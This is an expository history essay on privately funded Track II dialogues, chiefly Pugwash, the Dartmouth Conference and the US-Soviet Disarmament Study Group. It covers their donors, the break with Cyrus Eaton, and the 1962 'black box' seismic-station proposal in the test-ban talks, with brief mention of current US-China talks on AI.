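# Foundation-funded Track II dialogues between rival states on nuclear weapons and AI

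## What is a Track II dialogue, and how could it change policy?

Track II diplomacy is unofficial discussion of policy between people from rival states, often former officials, scientists or scholars, who do not speak for their governments. During the Cold War, Soviet and American scientists met this way to talk about nuclear weapons, and Chinese and American experts now meet to talk about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Foundations and rich individuals have paid for many of these meetings in the hope that the talks will change what governments do. Historians still argue about how often they have.

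Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, coined the term "Track Two" in 1981 for a practice that already existed. He contrasted it with "Track One", the official diplomacy between governments. He used the term to mean "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations" that might help to resolve their conflict, according to *Track Two Diplomacy* (Fraser, 2012). That definition includes many exchanges between ordinary citizens. The dialogues on nuclear weapons and AI are narrower, bringing together small groups of people who know the policy and, ideally, the policymakers.

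In a Track 1.5 dialogue, serving officials take part in a private capacity alongside the non-officials. Fraser also uses the label when non-officials arrive with something close to instructions from their governments, so the boundary with Track II isn't sharp. A backchannel, unlike either, is a secret line that carries messages between governments. Private people may carry the messages, but they speak for officials. Backchannels and Track II are easy to confuse because the same people can move from one to the other within weeks, as some did in the summer of 1967.

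### The "Pennsylvania" contacts

The Pugwash Conferences, which had brought together scientists from both Cold War blocs since 1957, held a small session in Paris in June 1967. *McNamara and Pugwash* (2009), a post on a Pugwash history blog, lists nine participants: three from France, three from the United States, two from the Soviet Union, and Joseph Rotblat, the secretary-general. They discussed how to stop the escalation of the Vietnam War, and at this stage their talks were Track II. One of the Americans was Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who also advised the Johnson administration.

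The session produced a plan for two Frenchmen to take a message to Hanoi, though *McNamara on Pugwash Role in Vietnam* (2009) acknowledges that it is unclear who approached whom. The two were Herbert Marcovich, a scientist, and Raymond Aubrac, a hero of the Resistance who, according to CNRS News, was among the founding patrons of Pugwash's French branch. Aubrac could count on a hearing because Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese president, was his daughter's godfather. They reached Hanoi on 24 July and met both Ho and the prime minister, Pham Van Dong. The historian Robert Brigham writes in *A Lost Chance for Peace in Vietnam* that Dong told them negotiations could begin as soon as the United States stopped bombing the North, and that Washington need not announce the halt.

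Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, then took charge of the channel, which was now official except for its couriers. On 11 August President Johnson approved a message for Kissinger to pass on. In it, the United States offered to stop the bombing if this would lead promptly to productive discussions, and said it assumed that North Vietnam would not take advantage of the pause. A White House lunch on 22 August produced a plan for the couriers. Chester Cooper (1967) recorded in a *Memorandum for the Record* that if Hanoi refused the two men visas, they should deliver the message to North Vietnam's representative in Paris. Hanoi refused, and on 25 August the couriers asked the representative to forward the message.

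Nobody at a Track II meeting has instructions of that kind. The Frenchmen did a little more than carry messages, though. They told Kissinger that the word "if" sounded too conditional next to the clause about not taking advantage, and they suggested a phrase that he translated as "with the understanding that". Washington accepted the change, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meetings.

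Accounts differ on what the channel achieved. *Pentagon Papers Part VI C 4*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, credits the "two unofficial Frenchmen" with careful and accurate reporting. It says that both governments treated the channel as a major one, but that it produced little beyond a clearer American offer. Brigham thinks there was a real chance, which American bombers destroyed by flying more than 200 sorties against the North on 20 August, four days before a promised pause around Hanoi. James Hershberg, in *International Peace Initiatives*, thinks Hanoi was not yet interested in negotiating because it was preparing the Tet Offensive of January 1968. He thinks the contacts helped only slightly, by prodding Johnson to make his offer public in a speech at San Antonio on 29 September.

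McNamara believed that this public offer became the foundation of the Paris peace talks of 1968. Nguyen Khac Huynh, who had worked in Hanoi's foreign ministry, later said that the contacts had encouraged colleagues who were planning for negotiations. Hershberg instead attributes the start of direct talks to military and political events, above all Johnson's decision in March 1968 to limit the bombing and leave the presidential race. Pugwash supplied the introductions, but whatever the 1967 backchannel accomplished was done under McNamara's direction, and American forces fought on until 1973. British Pugwash (2025) therefore overstates Pugwash's role when it says that the organization "played its part in bringing to an end the Vietnam War".

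Pugwash may also have provided a channel between Moscow and Israel. In a 1998 interview printed on the blog that carries *McNamara and Pugwash*, the American physicist Herbert York said that for five or six years after the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the main contact between the two was through two Pugwash participants, Yevgeny Primakov and Shalheveth Freier. York said they met in secret at Pugwash meetings, or used the meetings as an alibi, with both governments' approval.

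### What happens at a meeting

The convener is usually a university, a research institute or a non-profit organisation. Sometimes one institution from each country convenes the dialogue jointly, as the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University do for theirs on AI and national security. Other dialogues are run by a third party from outside the conflict. Fraser traces that model to John Burton, a former Australian diplomat who in the 1960s brought together people from Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia during a boundary conflict. Burton's "problem-solving workshop" is a small, informal group that meets repeatedly. An impartial facilitator steers participants away from official positions and towards the underlying causes of the conflict. The method reflects the training of its pioneers, many of whom had studied psychology or psychiatry. Dialogues on weapons also tend to be private and meet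 repeatedly, but they spend more of their time on technical questions.

Track II dialogues are small. The first Pugwash conference had 22 scientists from ten countries, and the organisers invited them as individuals, without a mandate from any government or group (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse 2018, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*). The choice of participants matters more than their number. George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's former Secretary of State, wrote in his *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that he wanted people "to whom others will listen when they come home". In 2011 he sponsored a session of an India–Pakistan dialogue on nuclear weapons at Stanford. The participants included people recently retired from very senior posts on the subject, and he found the discussions "tough, even brutal at times".

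York said that anyone can identify and invite former officials, but the hard part is inviting future ones, as Pugwash had done with Primakov, who later became Russia's foreign minister. Organisers also need participants who understand the technology, and few people have both that knowledge and access to ministers. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, complained that most participants in recent Track II talks on AI came from foreign policy and the military, with too few scientists and people from industry to keep the discussion technically sound.

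Most dialogues adopt some version of the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Participants commonly write papers for one another in advance, and these may stay private. Pugwash sent roughly 850 free copies of its conference proceedings to heads of state and its own members, while other groups publish a joint statement or recommendations. Often the only product is a conversation some weeks later, when a participant tells a former colleague in government what seems to worry the other side.

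### Two accounts of how it works

On one account, a dialogue changes policy by giving governments ideas. A retired negotiator knows what his government fears and what it would refuse, but he no longer has to defend its position, so he can try out a proposal that a serving diplomat could not mention without seeming to offer it. The group may come up with something new, or one side may persuade the other of an argument that the first side's experts worked out years before. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, says in *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026) that people in office lack the time for "100-hour dialogues" and "50-page studies" and rely on outsiders to scope out directions for them.

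The other account holds that dialogues matter first for the contact they create, and that any influence on policy comes later. People who meet year after year learn how the other side reasons and whom they can trust. They also learn things about intentions that official statements leave out, and they can reach each other when official relations break down. Rotblat took this view in 1958, when he wrote that the fact of the meetings was as important as their subjects. RAND's *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a study of dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, takes a similar view, treating them as a way to get participants used to thinking about security in more cooperative terms.

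An episode from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows both the appeal of the second account and its weakness. Rotblat spent several days on the telephone to Washington and Moscow, trying to call an emergency meeting of leading scientists from both countries. By his own account he quickly got approval from the highest authorities for a meeting in London. Then the crisis ended, and the meeting never took place. Rotblat drew the lesson that the channel was important because it could be set up so fast. Perhaps it was. But a channel that nobody used had no visible effect on the outcome, and one has to take its value on trust. (A 1989 article in the *Financial Times* went much further and had Pugwash colleagues conveying to the Russians the offer to trade American missiles in Turkey for Soviet ones in Cuba. Rotblat made no such direct claim.)

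The two accounts are compatible, and in a long-running dialogue the spread of ideas may depend on trust. A Soviet physicist was more likely to believe an argument about missiles from an American he had known for years. But the accounts call for different evidence. An idea leaves traces, such as a phrase or proposal that turns up later in a government paper, while trust leaves fewer.

### Four conditions

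For either account to hold in a particular case, four things have to be true.

1. **Learning.** Participants learned something or changed their minds.
2. **Transfer.** What they learned reached officials who could act on it. "Transfer" is the usual term in the literature for this passage from the unofficial dialogue to the official world.
3. **Action.** Those officials acted on it.
4. **Counterfactual effect.** The officials would not have done the same thing without the dialogue. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the dialogue never met.

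An invented case shows how they fit together. Two neighbours with nuclear weapons test missiles near their common border. At an unofficial meeting, a radar engineer from one country tells a retired general from the other that, for the first four minutes, his crews cannot distinguish a test from an attack. The general had always thought advance notice of tests was a needless courtesy, but now she considers it urgent. She writes to her former deputy, who works for her president's security adviser. Five months later, her country begins to give its neighbour 48 hours' notice of every test.

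The dialogue may have made no difference here, even though the general could understandably call it a success. If the navy had drafted the same rule a year earlier after a scare of its own, and the adviser was going to sign it anyway, then learning, transfer and perhaps even action all occurred, but the dialogue didn't change the outcome. If instead the draft had stalled because it had no sponsor, and the general's letter got it moving, then the dialogue did matter, though it may only have brought the rule forward by a couple of years.

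Historians and political scientists sort out such possibilities by process tracing, which tests a causal claim by looking for evidence of each step between the supposed cause and the outcome. Here the investigator would want the letter, the adviser's minutes, and something the general wrote before the meeting, to establish that she changed her mind. Distinctive details are stronger evidence than general resemblance. If the four-minute figure, which only the foreign engineer could have supplied, appears in the adviser's minutes, transfer is close to certain. If the minutes contain only a call for "greater transparency", the idea could have come from anywhere. The date of the navy's draft bears on the counterfactual effect, but even a complete file would leave some guesswork there, since no record can show what would have happened if the general had stayed at home.

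### Deniability

Real files are seldom complete because governments can disown a Track II meeting, which is also what makes the format useful. As Secretary of State, Shultz more than once had his officials tell a foreign government "in no uncertain terms" that Washington had nothing to do with some initiative. He was wary of such talks while in office because he feared they would confuse others about the American position. After leaving government, he came to value them for letting people explore ways forward "without committing anyone to anything". Edelman likewise says that governments have "total deniability" in the AI talks and can take up some of the results or walk away. A participant can therefore suggest a concession that would be dangerous for an official to propose.

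The rule against attributing remarks, which lets participants speak freely, also makes it hard for outsiders to find out who persuaded whom. An official who borrows an idea from a meeting with the adversary has good reason to present it as his own. Kraft and colleagues point out that many of the relevant government papers on nuclear matters remain classified. By contrast, historians can follow the "Pennsylvania" contacts almost day by day because the channel belonged to the government and officials wrote cables about it.

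For most Track II dialogues, the only remaining evidence of influence is the testimony of participants, who have an interest in claiming that they mattered. Shultz observed that well-run dialogues are often quiet while bad ones attract notice. If he is right, the public record understates the good they do. But a lack of publicity is not evidence that a particular dialogue worked, because a meeting that changed policy in secret and one that changed nothing can both leave no public record.

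The dialogues span almost seventy years. Pugwash first met in 1957 and the Dartmouth Conference, a US–Soviet dialogue among prominent citizens, in 1960. Pugwash's supporters connect it with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and with the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles, which are built to destroy incoming nuclear missiles. In the 1980s, Dartmouth's working groups and a new round of contacts between scientists coincided with Mikhail Gorbachev's changes to Soviet policy. Privately funded talks with Iranians preceded the nuclear deal of 2015. By mid-2026, Brookings and Tsinghua had been discussing AI and national security for seven years. The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and in 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume an official dialogue.

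## Who paid for Pugwash and Dartmouth, and what came with the money?

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. It warned that nuclear weapons threatened human survival and called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Russell's group in London had no money for a meeting. Within days Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist from Cleveland, offered to pay for one if the scientists met at his lodge in Pugwash, his home village in Nova Scotia. The Greek shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis made a similar offer but wanted the meeting held in Monte Carlo.

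*Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) describes how Russell's group held out for sponsors who set no conditions. They planned to meet in New Delhi in January 1957, and the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, liked the idea. But the historian Paul Rubinson found that their letters to rich people in several countries brought only small contributions and refusals, in a study quoted in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019). Then the Suez Crisis of autumn 1956 made the journey to India uncertain. The organisers went back to Eaton, and the first Pugwash conference met at his lodge in July 1957.

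### Eaton's patronage

Eaton, whose businesses included coal, iron, steel and a railway, paid for the whole 1957 conference and the next one, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in March 1958. He also lent the scientists his staff. His assistant Betty Royon and her secretaries typed up papers participants had finished at the last minute, and worked nights so that everyone had a record of the day's talks by morning. At Lac Beauport, with help from the British radiobiologist Patricia Lindop, they got through nearly 1,000 pages. Royon's office later sent 35,000 scientists a questionnaire about what the conferences should do, which nobody else in Pugwash had the means to attempt.

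When they took the money, Russell and Joseph Rotblat set their own condition that the scientists' conference stay strictly separate from Eaton's other activities. It did not stay separate. Eaton held his own retreats at the lodge every summer (one was about the Middle East, others were for college presidents), and neither he nor the newspapers bothered to distinguish them from the scientists' meetings. By November 1957 Eugene Rabinowitch, an American biophysicist on the organising committee, was complaining to Rotblat about Eaton's "drum beating" in the press.

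So the organisers looked for other money. For the third conference, at Kitzbühel and Vienna in September 1958, they had Austrian public funds, which the physicist Hans Thirring helped secure through his social-democratic connections. They still needed money for the Americans' travel, and an appeal in the United States raised $24,000 from about a dozen donors, including $10,000 from Eaton. Eaton came to the conference straight from visiting the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Moscow, and insisted on giving one of the closing speeches. Rotblat's history of the early conferences omits the speech.

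In July 1959 the committee tried holding a small meeting at Baden, near Vienna, without Eaton's money or staff. Rotblat judged it less effective than the others, "probably because of the lack of proper organization". Poor organization can't have been the only problem, since he also remembered very heated sessions about the deadlocked talks on a nuclear test ban. A month later the scientists were back in Nova Scotia as Eaton's guests, and Royon's office was running the meeting again.

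### The break of 1960

Eaton believed that the way to avoid nuclear war was to trust the Russians, and he said so in print and on air whenever he could. On American television in May 1958, he said that surveillance by the FBI and other agencies went further than the Gestapo's had. The House Committee on Un-American Activities announced that it would subpoena him but never did. That spring he sent Khrushchev the proceedings of the Lac Beauport conference and got a warm reply. A few days later he issued a public statement that discussed the conference, although the scientists had decided to publish nothing from it.

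In May 1960 Khrushchev broke up a summit in Paris after Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane. On his way home he waited at the airport for Eaton's delayed flight, gave Eaton's wife Anne a bouquet, and chatted with the couple in front of the cameras for twenty minutes. That summer Eaton accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in Pugwash before about 5,000 people.

Rabinowitch had explained why this mattered in a letter to Rotblat the year before. Pugwash, he wrote, aimed both to rouse the world's scientists to their responsibilities and to provide an indirect channel between governments. It could ignore doubts about its respectability when pursuing the first aim, but the second, which he cared about more, required the trust of the "establishments". He wanted participants who had careers to lose, such as strategists from the RAND Corporation and a scientific adviser to NATO.

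By 1960 the doubts were keeping people away. The committee had planned a conference in Moscow for April but postponed it because too few Americans with good standing in Washington would come. More Americans withdrew during the presidential campaign that summer, and Rotblat postponed the conference again. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who was likely to become John F. Kennedy's science adviser, told the committee in September that his colleagues feared attacks at home if they went. He also said the Americans had been working for two years to win their government's support for Pugwash and now seemed close to getting it.

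Three days later a news agency quoted Eaton as saying that the next session of "his" conference would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit physicists from Communist China. Rabinowitch and the other two American members of the committee, the geneticist Bentley Glass and the chemist Harrison Brown, replied with a letter in the October issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch edited. They acknowledged that Eaton had funded three conferences in Canada and helped to pay for the one in Austria, but said that he had not initiated the conferences or had any say in their content. He would not be allowed to fund another, though he could still come as a guest. The committee also took away Royon's role.

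The Soviet members had never shared the alarm. Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist, pointed out that there would have been no meetings without Eaton, and thought an efficient press officer could correct any wrong impressions. Khrushchev had hoped that an American capitalist would dispel the suspicion that Pugwash was a communist front, but in the United States Eaton made that suspicion worse.

The Moscow conference finally met at the end of November 1960, after Kennedy had won. Wiesner and the economist Walt Rostow both went, and both soon joined the new administration. Sachse argues that Pugwash could become a channel to Washington only on the terms the Americans had insisted on that autumn. She may be right, but it is hard to separate the effect of the break with Eaton from that of the end of the election campaign, which the scientists had given as their reason for staying away. Eaton was also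 in Moscow, where his Soviet hosts kept him quiet with a rule that nobody could speak to the press without consulting the committee.

### Pugwash without a patron

Rabinowitch had argued that Eaton's name was putting off other American sponsors, but they were slow to come forward after he had gone. The national groups had to pay for their own scientists' travel, and the central committee could add only a little, so fewer people came from distant countries. Pugwash had no central office for years because it could not count on the money to run one.

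In 1963 the American group's leaders estimated that they needed $50,000, which Karnofsky puts at roughly $500,000 in 2019 dollars. Most years they managed on about half that. In 1964 they took in $21,000 and spent all but $500 of it. By October 1965 they had received nearly $28,000 and had about $12,400 left, with $26,450 of expenses still to come. Even with $5,000 promised by the Christopher Reynolds Foundation, they would be about $9,000 short.

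The Ford Foundation, then by far the richest of these donors, began to give American Pugwash substantial help in 1965 and 1966. At one point it gave about $20,000 a year. By the end of March 1966 the group had $45,000 on hand, more than it had received in all of 1964. Time reported that Ford was making grants at a rate of $362 million a year around then, about 18,000 times what it gave American Pugwash.

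The Ford Foundation had been paying for other people to talk to the Russians since 1960, so its delay was not due to a lack of interest.

### Dartmouth

The first Dartmouth Conference opened on 28 October 1960, the month in which the scientists published their letter about Eaton. Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, arranged it. Ten Soviet visitors spent a week at Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire, with a similar group of Americans. Few of the participants were nuclear scientists. The playwright Alexander Korneichuk chaired the Soviet party, which included a composer, a film director, a radiologist and the general secretary of a union of Baptist churches. The Americans included the former ambassador George Kennan, the choreographer Agnes de Mille, and Wiesner and Rostow, who went to Moscow for Pugwash a few weeks later. The group discussed arms control, economic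 development, the psychology of peace, and what ordinary citizens could contribute to foreign policy.

Ford paid for the meeting and for the Americans' participation, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *U.S.-Soviet Amity in Hanover* (1960), which gives no figure. The college provided the rooms. The organisers planned the meeting with the State Department, and it was part of an exchange programme that Washington and Moscow had already agreed. Shepard Stone, who directed Ford's international affairs programme, sat on the planning committee with Cousins, and Stone's deputy, Waldemar Nielsen, took part in the discussions.

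Accounts differ on whose idea the Dartmouth series was. The *New York Times* credited Cousins at the time. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Meeting with the Russians* (1994), Stone decided in 1959 that it was time to talk to the Russians and called his old classmate John Sloan Dickey, then president of the college. The magazine's *International Amity* (1975) traces the series to a suggestion by President Eisenhower, whom the magazine had not mentioned in 1960. All three accounts could be true. If the 1994 account is right, the donor helped start the dialogue and also chose its location, much as Eaton had, though Stone did so by telephoning a friend rather than setting a condition.

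The meeting attracted very different attention from Eaton's, including praise for its funder that Eaton never received. The participants talked in private and put out a joint statement a few days after the Soviet visitors had left. In an editorial on 14 November, the *New York Times* predicted that some readers would suspect the Russians of having "hoodwinked" another group of Americans. It answered by listing Kennan, Rostow and other respectable participants, and it congratulated the Ford Foundation on financing the event.

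The Dartmouth conferences stopped for five years during the Vietnam War. Alla Bobrysheva, a Soviet organiser who had interpreted at the first one, recalled in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Alla Bobroshova interview* that they started again in 1969, and that the Ohio-based Kettering Foundation joined then. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Dartmouth Gives Its Name to U.S.-Soviet Understanding* records that Kettering and a Dartmouth dean spent months planning the seventh conference, in 1972, which the foundation sponsored. It also sponsored the ninth, in 1975. By the fourteenth, in 1984, it was administering the whole series, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Off the Record*. It was still underwriting the American team in 2016, as The Christian Science Monitor's *US-Russian citizens’ diplomacy, with a side of skeet-shooting* reported. Other donors gave less steadily. The Carnegie Corporation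 of New York gave one of the task forces "one-time funding" in 2009, a "final grant" in 2011 and, according to its *International Institute for Sustained Dialogue*, another final grant in 2014.

Pugwash never had a donor as steady as Kettering. Eaton might have become one, but Pugwash could not keep him as a donor because of his enthusiasm for the cause.

### The Study Group and McGeorge Bundy

Ford also paid for a smaller and more technical dialogue, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group. A committee of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences ran the American side. The committee's organisers began work in 1961, and Ford started funding it in 1963 under a new chairman, the Harvard chemist Paul Doty, who had attended the first Pugwash conference. The Academy's *RG XXI-B*, a guide to the committee's papers, places the first meeting with the Russians in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June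 1964. The meeting was off the record, and its subjects included the spread of nuclear weapons and missile defence.

The group then relied on Pugwash for several years because Soviet scientists could attend meetings more easily under that name. In December 1967, for example, the Pugwash group of the Soviet Academy of Sciences hosted the Americans for three days of talks in Moscow, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' record of the meeting, *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*. Separate bilateral meetings resumed in 1969 and continued until August 1975, after which the Ford grant ran out.

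McGeorge Bundy, president of the Ford Foundation for most of that time (1966 to 1979), funded informal contacts between American and Soviet scientists. As Kennedy's national security adviser, he had opposed such contacts when the physicist Leo Szilard proposed them. Evangelista (2025), in *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States*, suggests that Bundy treated the two cases differently because Szilard was a maverick, while Doty and his colleagues belonged to the establishment.

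Bundy's change of role was less dramatic than it looks, because he inherited both commitments. When he arrived, Ford had been funding the Study Group for three years and had begun to help Pugwash. But Bundy kept the Study Group going when he could have let its grant lapse. Its files include correspondence from 1968 to 1970 about extending and renewing the grant.

Bundy may not have changed his mind much, either. The Americans who went to Moscow in December 1967 were people a national security adviser would have known. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists Wiesner, who had been Kennedy's science adviser while Bundy was in the White House, as well as Doty and Franklin Long, who had both served on the President's Science Advisory Committee. Bundy could distrust Szilard's freelance diplomacy and approve of these people without much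 inconsistency. He had also left office, so unofficial talks no longer threatened to interfere with his own diplomacy.

Bundy's largest gift in the field went to universities. In March 1973 Ford's board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on arms control and international security. Harvard received $3 million for a new centre under Doty, sixty times the annual budget American Pugwash had hoped for ten years earlier. Cornell received $400,000 over five years, and MIT and an institute in Geneva also received grants. Doty and Bundy had worried that the arms control experts of the wartime generation would retire without successors. According to Harvard lore, they sketched the plan on a napkin over a pitcher of martinis in Aspen. Bundy avoided the foundation's usual procedures, and the money moved quickly.

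Evangelista uses these grants to mark the start of what he calls a golden age. He divides American funding of university research on security into eras. In the first, which lasted into the 1960s, much of the money came secretly from the government through the CIA, and most of it went to Princeton and Yale. Private foundations took over in the 1970s and 1980s. The MacArthur Foundation led the way from 1984 under Ruth Adams, who had attended the first Pugwash conference. In seven years she helped give away $133 million to 655 recipients. Private money shrank in the early 1990s, after the Cold War ended.

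The dialogues fit this scheme only loosely, which Evangelista allows for by calling his eras "ideal types." Eaton and Ford were openly paying for meetings with Russians well before 1970. This early open funding helped the scientists, who would have had a hard time convincing both governments that they spoke for themselves if the CIA had been paying.

### The Soviet side

The Soviet Union had no private foundations, so its participants depended on the state or on organisations that the state controlled. For Pugwash and the Study Group, the main one was the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Dartmouth's Soviet partners came largely from the Soviet Peace Committee. *Interview with Kosygin* (Church, 1971), a US senator's report on the sixth Dartmouth Conference, in Kiev, lists the Soviet delegation. Two of its three co-chairmen were vice-presidents of the Peace Committee, whose executive secretary also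 attended. The delegation also included the writer Boris Polevoi, who chaired the board of the Soviet Peace Fund. Polevoi had visited Eaton's farm outside Cleveland with a party of Soviet journalists in 1955, and wrote afterwards that he was extremely interested in Eaton's plan for a haven where thinkers from many countries could meet. He also attended the first Dartmouth Conference in 1960.

Church does not record who bought the Soviet delegates' tickets, but the money can hardly have been independent of the government. Soviet scientists also needed political permission to attend any meeting, and they could lose it at any time. The risk for the Americans was a funding shortfall, such as being a few thousand dollars short in October.

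Private money eventually reached the Russian side. Feldmann reported in *Amid growing tensions with Russia, a push for meaningful dialogue* that by 2018 a foundation belonging to Yuri Shafranik, a businessman and former energy minister, was funding Russian participation in the Dartmouth Conference.

### How far the donors' influence went

Eaton chose the location of the first conference, which accidentally gave the conferences their name. The American scientists wanted to drop the name Pugwash because it tied them to him. The committee's new press officer tried to replace it with "Conferences on Science and World Affairs". In 1962 the organisers compromised by using both names together, but everyone kept saying Pugwash.

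Donors also affected who was willing to attend, even when they had no part in choosing the guests, and this is a serious influence on a dialogue that hopes to reach officials. An American adviser with a security clearance ran little risk by accepting an invitation to a Ford meeting that the State Department knew about, but going to Moscow with a winner of the Lenin Peace Prize was riskier.

There is much less sign that Eaton influenced what the scientists discussed or concluded. They said he had no say in the content, but this is weak evidence on its own because they were trying to distance themselves from him. Comparing his public opinions with the conferences' work is a useful test. In a magazine interview published in January 1959, he called for the dismissal of Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, recognition of Communist China and a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union. The Pugwash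 conferences did not take up these proposals. Their statements were so cautious that journalists preferred to quote Eaton, and Sachse finds that readers often mistook his views for the scientists'. When the conference returned to his lodge in August 1959, it discussed chemical and biological weapons.

Ford and Kettering were better placed to shape an agenda than Eaton was. Stone helped plan the first Dartmouth Conference, and Kettering eventually ran the series. The Study Group sent Ford regular reports. None of this shows that a foundation dictated a topic or a conclusion, but that is difficult to rule out because the conferences were private. Kettering also helped bring Dartmouth's story to the public by publishing *Dialogue Sustained*, James Voorhees's long history of the conference, jointly with the U.S. Institute of Peace.

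A donor can also influence a field's findings by choosing whom to fund. Ford supported people who wanted the superpowers to limit their arsenals by treaty and were on good terms with the officials who would negotiate the limits. Evangelista calls this kind of arms control "a conservative alternative to nuclear disarmament", and notes that both sides kept adding warheads by the tens of thousands while they negotiated. Ford had no need to tell Doty's group to avoid recommending abolition. Rabinowitch thought the private meetings could do without scientists who campaigned for it in public, such as the chemist Linus Pauling.

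The British government made the clearest attempt to direct what participants said. Its officials had dismissed the early Pugwash conferences as communist fronts. Once they saw a use for the conferences, the Foreign Office backed the two held in England in 1962 and tried to influence who joined the British delegation and what its members would say.

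## Did Pugwash bring about the test ban and the limits on missile defence?

Pugwash's reputation for changing policy depends mainly on two treaties. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 barred the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from testing nuclear weapons anywhere except underground. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, surveyed what historians had written about the Pugwash conferences. According to Open Philanthropy, the foundation that supported the review, historians linked these two agreements most closely to Pugwash. But Rubinson warned that the conferences' influence is hard to establish because the meetings were private and left no institutional archive. The case that Pugwash influenced the test ban is weaker than the case that it influenced the ABM Treaty.

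### The quarrel over inspections

Public demand for a test ban began with fallout from a 15-megaton bomb that the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Radioactive debris fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew died. Roughly half the radioactivity rose into the stratosphere and came down around the world over several years, as the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel (2025) explains in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*. A worldwide movement against testing followed.

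Governments could detect an atmospheric test from far outside the country that carried it out, but underground tests were harder to detect. In 1958 Eisenhower, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed to have scientists study the problem. According to the National Security Archive, the experts met in Geneva that summer and reviewed the methods then available, which were air sampling, sound waves, seismic waves and electromagnetic signals. The main evidence of a contained underground explosion is its tremor, which can be very similar to that of a small earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor, but the Soviet government suspected the inspectors would be spies.

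The two sides then argued for years about the number of inspections. The chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, explained how his government calculated the number it wanted in a letter printed in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963). Washington wanted one inspection a year for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists had said there were no more than 60 of these a year on their territory, which meant 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, and on their figures Washington would have wanted up to 20 inspections. Moscow had accepted inspections in principle but withdrew its acceptance in November 1961.

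### The black boxes

The tenth Pugwash conference met in London from 3 to 7 September 1962, during this deadlock. Three American and three Soviet scientists signed a statement there proposing a large network of unmanned seismic stations. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) *Newsletter* (1962), sealed instruments would record tremors inside each country, and the host would periodically hand them over to an international authority, which would check them and analyse the records. The signatories hoped the authority would then have enough data to "need to request very few on-site inspections". This appealed to Moscow because sealed instruments, unlike visiting inspectors, could not be used to observe missile bases.

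It is less clear whose idea this was. Khrushchev credited two British scientists, Edward Bullard and William Penney. Kennedy's advisers told him it was a Soviet proposal. British Pugwash credits American and Russian scientists. The Federation pointed out that the American government had already suggested unmanned stations in earlier negotiations, as a supplement to manned ones, although now people from both sides had signed the proposal.

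The suggestion reached both governments quickly. Three weeks after the conference ended, Khrushchev asked Kennedy whether he had noticed it (*Khrushchev to Kennedy*, 1962). Khrushchev offered to accept two or three automatic stations on Soviet soil, with others near the borders, if this would make agreement easier. He was encouraged that prominent American scientists had approved of the scheme, and wrote that "it appears that the scientists are already in agreement."

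Kennedy discussed the letter the next day with two former ambassadors to Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson and Charles Bohlen, and taped the conversation. In the transcript, which Naftali and Zelikow edited as *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, Kennedy worries about a pause in underground testing that nobody could police. Thompson suggests that the automatic stations might help. Bohlen replies that no instrument could distinguish certain natural events from a nuclear explosion, so someone would still have to inspect the site.

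Few ideas from unofficial meetings can be traced so clearly. Khrushchev named the conference and the two Britons, so the idea almost certainly reached him from there.

The governments' scientists were less impressed than Khrushchev. In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, his reply that October, Kennedy called the suggestions interesting but said that far more than two or three stations would be necessary, plus a modest number of inspections. Macmillan also told the House of Commons on 22 November that the scheme would require a very large number of instruments, that people would have to service and replace them, and that "spoofing", or interfering with the instruments, was a problem (Hansard, 1962). Russell nevertheless cited the scheme in a letter to the *New York Times*, and Kissinger replied. BRACERS, the catalogue of Russell's correspondence, lists a letter from Rotblat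 to the newspaper that December answering Kissinger's comments.

Kennedy was less enthusiastic by the end of the year. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963), dated 28 December, he said that the American signatories had spoken as individuals, had not discussed the matter with responsible officials, and included no seismologists. He said their agreement meant only that the subject deserved more study. Khrushchev had read too much into their signatures, an easy mistake for a leader whose own country's delegates rarely spoke without permission.

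Even so, the boxes entered the official negotiations. In the same letter Kennedy complained that the three sites Khrushchev had offered were outside the areas with the most earthquakes. He asked for groups of stations near Kamchatka and Tashkent, and suggested that stations in Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan might reduce the number needed on Soviet soil. On 7 January Khrushchev agreed to move two of his sites. By February the American proposal also included black boxes, along with eight inspections a year, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Scientists at Harvard Back JFK's Policy*.

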